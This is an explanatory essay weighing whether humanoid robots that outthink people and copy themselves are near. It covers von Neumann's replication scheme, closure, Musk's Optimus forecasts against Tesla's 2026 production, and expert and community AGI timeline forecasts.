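# Humanoid machines that outsmart people and copy themselves: near prospect or science fiction?

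## What the claim says and what would have to be true

A self-replicating humanoid robot with more than human intelligence would combine three fields that have mostly developed separately. Artificial intelligence researchers try to build machines that reason, plan and learn. Humanoid robotics researchers build machines with roughly human arms, torso and reach, so that they can work in places and with tools designed for people. The study of self-replicating machines, by far the smallest of the three fields, goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. Some predictions now bring the three fields together, such as Elon Musk's claim that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, will build copies of itself.

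How near such machines are depends largely on how one interprets the claim. It contains three predictions: machines will outthink people, human-shaped robots will do general physical work, and these machines will copy themselves. Each has a weak version that came true long ago or could come true soon, and a strong version that requires far more.

### What would count

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, so superiority at one task cannot be the test for outthinking people. The usual standard is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across nearly all kinds of thinking work. Definitions differ, above all on whether physical work counts. A definition that includes tasks such as wiring a house already requires a body, and forecasters who use it will name later dates than those who count only desk work. It is clearer to limit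 AGI to thinking and treat the body as a separate requirement. "Outsmart", taken literally, means superintelligence, or AI that clearly exceeds the best people in nearly all kinds of thinking. A fair test would give the system weeks of professional work in occupations that nobody picked in advance and compare its results with those of good practitioners.

Walking is the smaller part of the physical problem. A humanoid robot may have legs or, in looser usage, wheels. To do general work, it needs dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects reliably by hand, using touch as well as sight. Unlike a backflip on a stage, a full shift in an unfamiliar workshop would be evidence of dexterity, provided nobody steers the robot from a distance. Such remote control, called teleoperation, can make a robot look far more capable than it is.

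Self-replication means that a machine or system makes a working copy of itself that can in turn make copies. A robot that helps to assemble another robot has not replicated itself unless the new robot can also make copies. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes a simple check called the "Fertility Test", in which the copy has to build a further copy, repeating everything the original did. Copying the software alone does not replicate a humanoid machine either. An AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, so copying the weights copies the model but does not produce an arm or a motor.

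"Near" also needs a date. A generous reading is about 2036, a decade from now, and a stricter one is 2030.

### The parts can come separately

A machine smarter than people could run in a data centre and act through text and code, without a robot body. A physically capable robot needs only the judgement of a competent warehouse worker.

Replication requires neither a human form nor superhuman intelligence. Bacteria replicate without a brain, and the lunar factory that the NASA team sketched would have had mining machines modelled on front loaders and paving machines that melt soil with focused sunlight, but nothing in human form. Freitas and Gilbreath write that von Neumann's imagined machine follows its instructions "without really understanding what it is doing". They add that people could steer the lunar factory from Earth by remote control, or live inside it and help it reproduce.

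The claim can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, each individual robot outsmarts people and can produce another like itself. Nobody should expect this soon, if only because robots need chips and a chip plant would not fit inside a humanoid. On the loose reading, AI that outthinks people directs an industry of humanoid robots, which do most of the work of making more robots. This forecast is worth taking seriously, and there is a good argument for the human shape, since existing factories, tools and staircases already fit it.

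The idea of a single machine that looks human, outsmarts people and copies itself owes more to fiction than to engineering. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) played with the idea that machines reproduce through the people who build them. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people of synthetic flesh, made in a factory, who outwork their makers and finally kill them. They cannot reproduce, and a character has burnt the only written recipe for making them, so they face extinction until two of them fall in love in the last scene. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), automated underground factories begin to design killing machines that pass for human, and in his "Autofac" (1955) a factory scatters seeds that grow into new factories. *The Terminator* (1984) combined the superior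 mind, the human shape and the automatic factory in one film. These stories are not evidence for or against a forecast, but they may explain why people imagine a self-copying machine as a person, when it would be more like an industrial estate.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Freitas and Gilbreath collect several old arguments that no machine could copy itself. One holds that a machine must contain a description of itself to build a duplicate. Because the description is part of the machine, it must also contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Another is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, so no number of cars could build the assembly line that made them.

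Von Neumann's answer uses a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, sets out what each does. The constructor, call it A, takes a coded description of any machine and builds that machine. The copier, B, takes a description and produces a second one, mark for mark, without interpreting it. The controller, C, runs the other two in order. The description is a tape carrying the code for A, B and C together. Copying then goes like this:

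1. The complete machine, A + B + C with its tape, sits among a supply of parts.
2. C starts B, which duplicates the tape.
3. C starts A, which reads the tape as instructions and builds a new A + B + C. The newcomer has no tape yet.
4. C attaches the spare tape to the newcomer and lets it go.

There are now two complete machines, and the second can do whatever the first did. The regress never starts because the tape describes only A, B and C, not itself, and the machine simply copies it for the offspring. The machine uses the tape both as instructions to carry out and as an object to copy. Living cells use their genes in the same two ways, and von Neumann drew this distinction before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

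The scheme also answers the argument about cars. If the code for any other machine D is added to the tape, A + B + C will build A + B + C + D and copy the expanded tape into it, so the child can do more than the parent. A random change in the code for D passes to all later generations, which is enough in principle for evolution.

This proves that self-replication involves no contradiction, but it shows almost nothing about whether such a machine could be built in practice. The physical version of von Neumann's machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picking them up one at a time and throwing each back until it finds the one its tape calls for. The scheme assumes that the sea already contains exactly the components the machine needs. Von Neumann warned that choosing parts that are too large would define the problem away, while choosing parts that are too small would raise too many questions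 about the structure of matter. The scheme also leaves out fuel and energy, and *From Idea to Reality* adds that it has no provision for repair, so any knock from outside could disable the machine. The only version von Neumann designed in detail exists on a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules. The machine and its tape would fill roughly 200,000 squares, and the first computer implementation, with some simplifications, appeared in 1995.

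However intelligent a machine is, computing power alone does not guarantee that it can copy itself, because copying also depends on what its surroundings allow and supply. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) demonstrate this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* with an artificial world, a row of cells that all obey one rule. Small moving units in this world can perform any computation that a computer can, but a unit halts when it comes close to another or enters a cell that another has marked. No information passes between units, and the paper proves that no active pattern in this world can go on multiplying. Our own world does permit replication, as bacteria show, and the theorem does not make copying a robot any harder.

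### Closure

An example from Freitas and Gilbreath shows the problem with the sea of parts. They imagine a long row of identical industrial robots, all complete except that every robot after the first is missing a fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts working and can do the same for the next in line. By the letter of the definition, the first robot has replicated.

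The fuse robot lacks closure, which is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicating system can supply itself. It makes none of its parts, and even the fuse arrives on a belt. It refines no metal or silicon. Its electricity comes from the building, and the program that its neighbour will run was already in the neighbour. Its closure is about zero on every count, and the factory that produced the row of robots did nearly all the work of replication.

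Closure is a matter of degree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better-equipped robot weighs 60 kilograms and can make 57 kilograms of its copy, but the other 3 kilograms, chips and precision bearings, must come from outside. Its closure of parts is then 95 percent by mass. The NASA team called such imported parts "vitamin parts" because the system needs only a small amount of them but cannot do without them. A high percentage can mislead, because the missing 3 kilograms may be the hardest to make, and the number of copies can never exceed the number of chip sets that someone delivers.

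Full closure asks for more than the parts list of the robot. A system that reaches it, according to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, makes every component of itself and also all the tools that make those components. Tools have parts too, and those parts need tools. Does the chain ever end? Freitas and Gilbreath give the condition. Let each part require, on average, *r* new parts in the machinery that makes it. Starting from *N* parts, the total is

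*N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + … = *N* / (1 − *r*), as long as *r* is less than 1.

A design with 1,000 parts then grows to 2,000 if *r* is 0.5, and to 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the parts list never ends and the system cannot close. Designers can lower *r* by using a small set of standard parts and machines that can each make many of them.

A self-replicating system must be able to make all its parts, and also to make enough of them fast enough. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, credits the NASA study with separating these two requirements. A plant that can make every part it needs, but only one bearing a month, meets the first requirement but will hardly grow. A closed system can still take in sunlight and ore from outside, as long as it gathers them itself.

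The NASA team set this out as a four-phase programme, which is a useful scale for judging any announcement about robots that build robots. In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a duplicate from supplied parts and subassemblies, copies its own program into it and switches it on. In Phase B, the system also makes other useful products. In Phase C, people deliver only ingots, bars and sheets, so the system has to make its own parts, as well as parts for the machines that make them. In Phase D, it gets only soil and ore of the kind found in nature. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than A and B, and D to be the hardest. To get from Phase A to Phase D, the system would have to do most of what the mining, chemical and machine-tool industries do.

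On Earth, unlike on the Moon, robots could copy themselves using industry that already exists. Freitas and Gilbreath remark that the industrial economy, including its human workers, already makes all of its own machines. Robots could take over the jobs in its mines, refineries and chip plants one after another, without first building a compact factory from bare ground. Human labour is then the most important input from outside the robot system, and the share of it that robots can replace is probably a better measure of progress than the share of parts they can make.

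### Putting the odds together

The whole claim can be unlikely even if each prediction in it is more likely than not. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances for 2036 are 70 percent for AI that outthinks people, 70 percent for a capable humanoid, and 60 percent for robots that replicate with few imports. If the three are independent, the chance of getting all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 percent.

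They do have something to do with one another, though, and the general rule allows for it:

P(mind, body and copying) = P(mind) × P(body, given mind) × P(copying, given mind and body).

Better AI should help to design hands, train the software that moves them and plan factories, which raises the later terms. But it could also lower them, because a very capable AI might design factories where a human shape has no use, leading to replicating industry without humanoids. The table keeps the same three overall chances and changes only how they depend on one another.

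| How the parts relate | Body, given mind | Copying, given both | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 60% | 29% |
| Success in one helps the others | 85% | 80% | 48% |
| Success in one works against the others | 60% | 50% | 21% |

The probability that all three parts come true can't exceed that of the least likely part, here 60 percent, no matter how strongly the parts help each other. It could be as low as zero, if exactly one part fails in every possible future. It seems more plausible that the parts help each other, although intelligence alone can't do physical work such as smelting copper.

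Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look too unlikely. If someone splits any event into ten steps, gives each an 80 percent chance and multiplies them as if they were independent, the result is 11 percent, largely because there are so many steps. The figure for each later step has to be its chance given that the earlier steps succeeded. It also has to account for timing. If the mind arrives in 2030, a capable body takes four more years and the factories another five, all three steps succeed, but the last is finished in 2039, three years after the claim's 2036 deadline.

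## Elon Musk's claim that the Optimus robot will build copies of itself

Optimus is a humanoid robot that Elon Musk's car company, Tesla, has been developing since 2021. Musk made his best-known statement about self-copying robots while discussing the plans of his rocket company, SpaceX. At the start of February 2026, SpaceX announced a merger with his AI company, xAI, and said it eventually wanted to launch a terawatt of AI computing hardware each year. Ryan Dahl, a user of the social network X, asked whether this was how von Neumann probes start, meaning spacecraft that copy themselves from whatever they find on arrival. Musk answered yes on 3 February, in a post that Finviz (2026) reprinted, calling Optimus "the first Von Neumann machine" and predicting that it would be able to build a civilization unaided on any suitable planet.

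Musk gave no date in the post and did not say what the robots would bring with them. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus' most sci-fi potential yet* treats the post as a repeat of earlier remarks. A fuller version followed around 23 March, according to Basenor's *Elon Musk* (2026). Webull quotes Musk as saying in that version that about a million Optimus robots and about a gigawatt of solar power "will constitute the first Von Neumann Probe", able to replicate entirely from local materials on any sufficiently large planet or moon.

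The March version is easier to defend because it no longer requires one robot to copy itself. Instead, an industry of a million robots would replicate itself, which is close to the loose reading of the claim, though Musk does not mention superhuman AI here. But he also chooses the hardest kind of replication, working entirely from local materials, which is Phase D of the NASA programme. The robots would have to build mines, smelters and chip plants before they could make another million robots. A gigawatt shared among a million robots is one kilowatt each, which would have to power both the robot and its share of the industry.

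Getting the first million robots to the Moon would itself be hard. If each robot weighs 60 kilograms and SpaceX's Starship can land 100 tonnes of cargo there, the robots alone would fill 600 ships, and each ship would need extra launches to refuel it in orbit. For a single crewed landing, a NASA safety panel expects about 22 flights and Musk expects 6 to 8, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. At those rates, delivering the robots would take between 3,600 and 13,200 launches. Cargo ships that stay on the Moon would need less fuel, but this count leaves out the solar panels and every other machine.

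### The forecasts since 2021

Musk gave no date for his forecast that Optimus will build copies of itself, so nobody can score it, but he has dated many of his other forecasts for the robot. The robot he presented in 2021 was a person in a suit, as Fortune (2023) recalled. He gave two different production targets for 2025, 10,000 robots (Electrek) and 5,000 (Longport).

| Forecast made | What Musk forecast | What happened |
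|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Partly met. An early robot walked on stage in September 2022, but Tesla had to wheel in the newer Optimus |
| April 2022 | Production could start in 2023 | About three years late |
| September 2022 | Orders within three to five years, at a price probably below $20,000 | Open until late 2027. Tesla takes no orders and has published no price |
| July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 | Missed. Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, Electrek reports |
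| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Missed |
| During 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Musk reportedly gave up the first target, mainly because of the hands, according to Longport. The second is out of reach |
| October 2025 | Third version ready to show in early 2026 | Missed. Electrek reported a further delay in the spring |
| October 2025 | Mass production to begin by the end of 2026 | Production began in October 2026, at low volume |
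| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |
| December 2026 | Robots could start reaching homes in about a year | Open |

Musk has predicted start dates more accurately than the number of robots Tesla will make. He forecast a production start by the end of 2026 a year before production began. But his forecast of 50,000 robots for 2026 was far too high. Even if Tesla had built 1,000 a week from the beginning of August to the end of December, it would have made only about 22,000.

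The forecast date for supplying other companies has moved back, though more slowly than time has passed. If "2026" in the July 2024 forecast meant the middle of that year, deliveries were expected in 24 months. In October 2026 they were expected in about 14 months, so the wait had shortened by 10 months over 27 months. At that pace, the first outside deliveries would come around the end of 2029. If Musk meant the end of 2026, the same calculation gives late 2028. Two forecasts are weak evidence of a trend, but either date seems a better guess than the official one.

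### Production at the end of 2026

Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started to build Optimus on high-volume lines in Fremont, California, where it made its Model S and Model X cars until May. The quarterly update quoted in Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) describes these robots as the first of production quality and the manufacturing process as fit for a commercial product. Tesla lists Fremont as in an "early ramp" and a second Optimus factory, in Texas, as under construction. The update gives no price or count of robots built, and EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that it sets no production target.

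The best figures for actual output come from a report in the technology publication *The Information*, summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Its managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla has not disclosed production numbers, so outsiders cannot check these figures.

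The much larger figure of 20,000 a week is the rate at which the Fremont line would reach its design capacity of a million robots a year. cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* reports that Musk said in October this would probably take at least a year, perhaps longer, because parts of the design were still changing. The press has been less careful. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) gave the figure as his aim for the end of 2027, and the headline of TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* can give the impression that Tesla was about to reach it. Tesla warns in its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that installed capacity is not the current production rate. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026), Musk did not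 claim when he spoke to shareholders on 3 December that Tesla would build a million robots in 2027.

If "several hundred" means 500, Tesla was producing robots at 2.5 percent of the planned rate in August. It would have to double its output a little more than five times to reach that rate. This is conceivable, since output grew roughly tenfold between the second quarter and August, but going from dozens to hundreds is easier than the growth that remains. In a summer call transcribed by AllMind, Musk told analysts to expect the first stretch of the growth curve to be "quite flat and long".

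The robots' abilities matter more here than their number. Lambert writes that Tesla keeps most of them for testing, training and data collection. The few in its factories work under supervision in tightly controlled areas, and engineers program them for specific tasks. They cannot yet handle varied work on their own. Lambert also reports that their hands are fragile and that suppliers cannot maintain quality at high volume.

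Musk concedes much of this. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on the October call he named the AI, the electromechanical design and the reliability as unsolved, and said that a robot must not wear out after a month of use. He agreed with one of his engineers that the hand is the main difficulty. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they do not heal. The AI lacks data because Tesla can learn from millions of cars on the road but has no such fleet of robots. The company therefore plans an "Optimus Academy", in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks. At 500 a week, building those robots would take 20 to 40 weeks.

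Public demonstrations have not settled how much Optimus does unaided. The stock-market article *Tesla Aktie* recounts that a robot fell over backwards at a demonstration in Miami in December 2025, and that its hand movements as it fell started a debate about whether someone was steering it. In October, Musk promised that within a month or two he would release a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Even a convincing video would be little evidence that the robot can work reliably for a full shift.

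Musk's most informative comment for judging self-replication was about parts. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," he told analysts in the summer, so Tesla had to build one or make the parts itself. He and SpaceX are also planning a chip plant in Texas called Terafab, partly to supply the robots. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) gives his timetable and cost estimate for the plant: a first test chip in May or June 2027, industrial-scale production towards the end of 2028, and a cost that could eventually pass $100 billion.

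All this raises the closure of Musk's companies, not of the robots, because people and conventional machines do the work. A chip plant also depends on equipment from specialised makers such as the Dutch firm ASML. Performing single programmed tasks in a supervised area falls well short even of Phase A on the NASA scale, which would require one Optimus to assemble another from supplied parts.

### What Musk and his rivals stand to gain

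Musk said in September 2025 that Optimus would one day make up 80 percent of Tesla's value (Fortune, 2025). MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that in December 2026 he guessed roughly that it would make up about the same share of Tesla's revenue. Investors who believe him have a reason to hold shares in a company whose quarterly profit had just fallen by 43 percent. Musk also has a personal interest. Teslarati reports that he defended his 2025 pay plan, which includes the delivery of a million robots among its goals, partly by arguing that he needs control of Tesla if it is going to build a robot army.

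Musk still seems to be sincere. Tesla gave up two car models to make room for Optimus, and it expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, up from about $8.5 billion the year before, with the robot among the main reasons. People rarely spend that much on something they don't believe in. But a sincere forecaster with a large stake can still get dates badly wrong, as the table suggests Musk usually does.

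Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells chips and simulation software to robot makers. At the CES trade fair in January 2026, he said that robots with human-level capabilities would arrive that year. If he meant the range of manual work that an ordinary person can do, the state of Tesla's robots in December is strong evidence against the forecast, because their hands wore out and they were limited to set tasks. The forecast could be called correct if walking counts as a human-level capability. Nvidia earns money from every company that tries to build a humanoid, including those that fail, so Huang gains more from general optimism about robots than from any particular machine.

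Brett Adcock founded Figure, a Californian company that makes only humanoids. Early in 2025 he said that Figure could ship 100,000 robots over four years, and the company later announced a factory for up to 12,000 a year in which its own robots would help with the work. He forecast that in 2026 humanoids would do household tasks unsupervised for days in unfamiliar homes. Figure is a private company funded largely by investors, and such forecasts help it raise money.

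La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that robots from Adcock's company, Figure, spent eleven months at a BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and took part in more than 30,000 production cycles. This is better evidence for his forecast than a stage demonstration because it comes from months of real production. But the robots did a limited set of jobs at a familiar site, and his forecast is about unfamiliar homes.

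The three men agree that capable humanoids are close, but their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one man's claim, because they all sell into the same market and none would gain from telling customers to wait ten years.

### Late but large

Musk's defenders have a good argument from his record elsewhere. Many people in the space industry doubted that reusing rocket boosters would pay. SpaceX first landed an orbital booster in December 2015, reused one in 2017 and has since landed boosters hundreds of times. Its Falcon Heavy rocket flew in 2018, five years after the date Musk first gave. Tesla's Model 3 is a closer comparison because it involved a production line. Musk promised 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, and Tesla reached that rate about six months late. On this view, we should expect what Musk predicts to happen, but a few years late.

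This seems a reasonable rule for the number of robots. Adding five years to the end of 2027 gives 20,000 a week by about 2032, comfortably before 2036. But the rule assumes demand for that many robots, which depends on whether they can do varied work. Self-driving cars are a better comparison for that. In 2019 Musk forecast a million driverless taxis for the following year. By autumn 2026 Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles without supervision, according to a company post reproduced by ETV Bharat. Infobae reports that Tesla was still using remote operators to move stuck vehicles. More than six years after Musk's forecast, the taxi service exists but is small, and driving is a narrower skill than general manual work.

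The rule helps much less with self-replication. SpaceX could learn to land boosters on flights that customers had already paid for, and when a landing failed, it lost only a booster that its rivals would have thrown away anyway. The early steps towards robots that build robots could pay for themselves in a similar way, because each assembly job that Optimus takes over saves Tesla some wages. But as long as Tesla can buy chips, bearings and refined metal, it has little commercial reason to take the later steps and develop robots that make them from ore, and on Earth it may never have one. Replication from local materials only becomes worth the money on the Moon or Mars, where there are no suppliers.

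Musk's forecasts about Mars are therefore a fairer comparison for his Optimus claim than his rocket boosters are. In 2017 he presented a plan to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022, and neither has flown. That plan needed only a working rocket. The von Neumann probe also needs a million capable robots and a version of most heavy industry that those robots can build from bare ground.

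## Forecasts of when machines will outthink people

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI for about as long as they have been trying to build it, and the early forecasts were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Forecasters today put one precisely worded question to many people, recruit people who have forecast other events well, or extrapolate measured trends. Most of them have less to gain from an early date than Musk, Huang or Adcock. Their dates for machines that outthink people still range from 2027 to almost 2100, partly because the questions are worded differently.

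### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's experts are AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. At its launch in 2025, the panel had 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy and 60 superforecasters, who earned that label with accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

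The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute counts a commercially available system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the same human labour.

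This definition sets a higher bar than matching skilled people but a lower one than superintelligence, which has to beat the best. A system that beat nearly all accountants, lawyers and programmers but not film editors would fail to meet it, and so would a better system that its developer kept for internal use. The definition excludes plumbing, nursing and all other mainly physical work, so a panelist can expect AGI in 2035 and no useful humanoid until 2060 without contradiction.

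The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI in this sense would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100, and their median year was 2047.

The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests about 2057.

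The same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent, by 2039. If that chance builds up evenly from mid-2026, it reaches roughly 16 percent by the end of 2036. These estimates are rough because they multiply the median answers to two separate questions, and perhaps no single expert holds both views.

The institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, not when it would exist. People may take years to agree that an existing system is AGI, so the answers include some delay. Questions about what other panelists will say are also easy to misreport. The institute revised its first report on the panel after a critic found that it had misdescribed the answers to one such question (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*).

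In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the great majority of the forecasts fell far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

### The automated coder

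The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives much earlier dates. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its usual milestone is the "Automated Coder", which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

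In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to estimate when this will happen. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are:

- an uplift of 2 today
- a doubling time of five months for the part above 1
- an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives.

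The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, or until about May 2028 if counted from August 2026.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The part above 1 is then only 0.04 and must double almost nine times to reach the milestone, which moves the date to spring 2030. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, surveyed its staff in April, and their average estimate was 4. With that figure and the group's faster doubling time of 3.5 months, the milestone is nine months away, in May 2027.

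The group also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have unconsciously preferred numbers that confirmed their views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent.

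These forecasts are conditional too, because they assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. An Automated Coder would replace people in only one occupation, whereas the institute's definition requires machines to replace them in every non-physical occupation.

The group has also revised its forecasts several times. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after a METR report on the pace of research at Anthropic, the group revised its forecast again. According to the new forecast, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and the chance that AI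 can automate all white-collar work before 2028 is between 35 and 65 percent, depending on the group member. Eli Lifland's median for the AI researcher had been about 2030. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has warned about fast progress for years, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

Forecasters are right to revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a forecast that moves several years later and then back again within 19 months cannot be precise to within a year or two.

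### How much the wording matters

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the predicted date for general AI depends on how it is defined. The question on "weakly general AI" requires one system that does well on a text conversation test, a set of language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The question on the "first general AI system" requires a harder conversation test, high scores on expert-level questions and programming problems, and the ability to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from the instructions. In July 2026, Metaculus listed median forecasts of August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

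People often quote "the Metaculus date for AGI" without saying which question they mean. In January 2026, Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline* gave the date as November 2027, which probably refers to the weak version. Even the strong version requires less intellectual ability than the institute's definition, because it doesn't test whole occupations or cost. It also requires a robot to build one model car, which would be evidence of dexterity but not of the ability to work a full shift.

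Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the fourth round, which the group published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance of such machines by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in 2023.

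AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the answer was 2098. That is 56 years after the date given for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. Taken at face value, it should be no later, since occupations consist of tasks. In the 2023 round, published by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, the gap was 69 years (2047 against 2116). AI Impacts does not know why. Perhaps people who picture a whole job, such as a surgeon's, think of obstacles that do not occur to them when they read "every task".

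| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Physical work? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | No | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | One assembly task | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Yes | 2042 |
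| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all desk jobs | No | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | All occupations fully automatable | Yes | 2098 |

The researchers in the AI Impacts survey named an earlier date than the expert panel, even though their definition also requires machines to lay bricks and they answered 16 months before the panel did. Definitions alone therefore don't explain the difference. Who answers and how they picture the question seem to matter at least as much as what the definition covers.

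AI Impacts heard back from only 10 percent of the researchers it invited, and it thinks staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its names. A later survey with a looser definition had very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October about AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent said it already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years, but more than half thought reaching that level would take a fundamental breakthrough.

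### What AI could do by the end of 2026

Forecasters have been most obviously too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, though superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3 percent and specialists in the field at 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

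The median expert on the panel gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar prize each. In November 2026 Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. A computer can check each step of such a proof, but people still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem, and the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication. If the proof holds up, it came about 14 years before the date in the panel's forecast.

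METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task at which an AI model succeeds with a given frequency. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. By May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 percent. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the two 80 percent figures are not strictly comparable, but that change alone cannot explain a sevenfold rise in about half a year.

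This result came out while the expert panel was still answering questions about it. The median expert expected the best 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. Mythos nearly reached those levels more than seven months before the end of the year.

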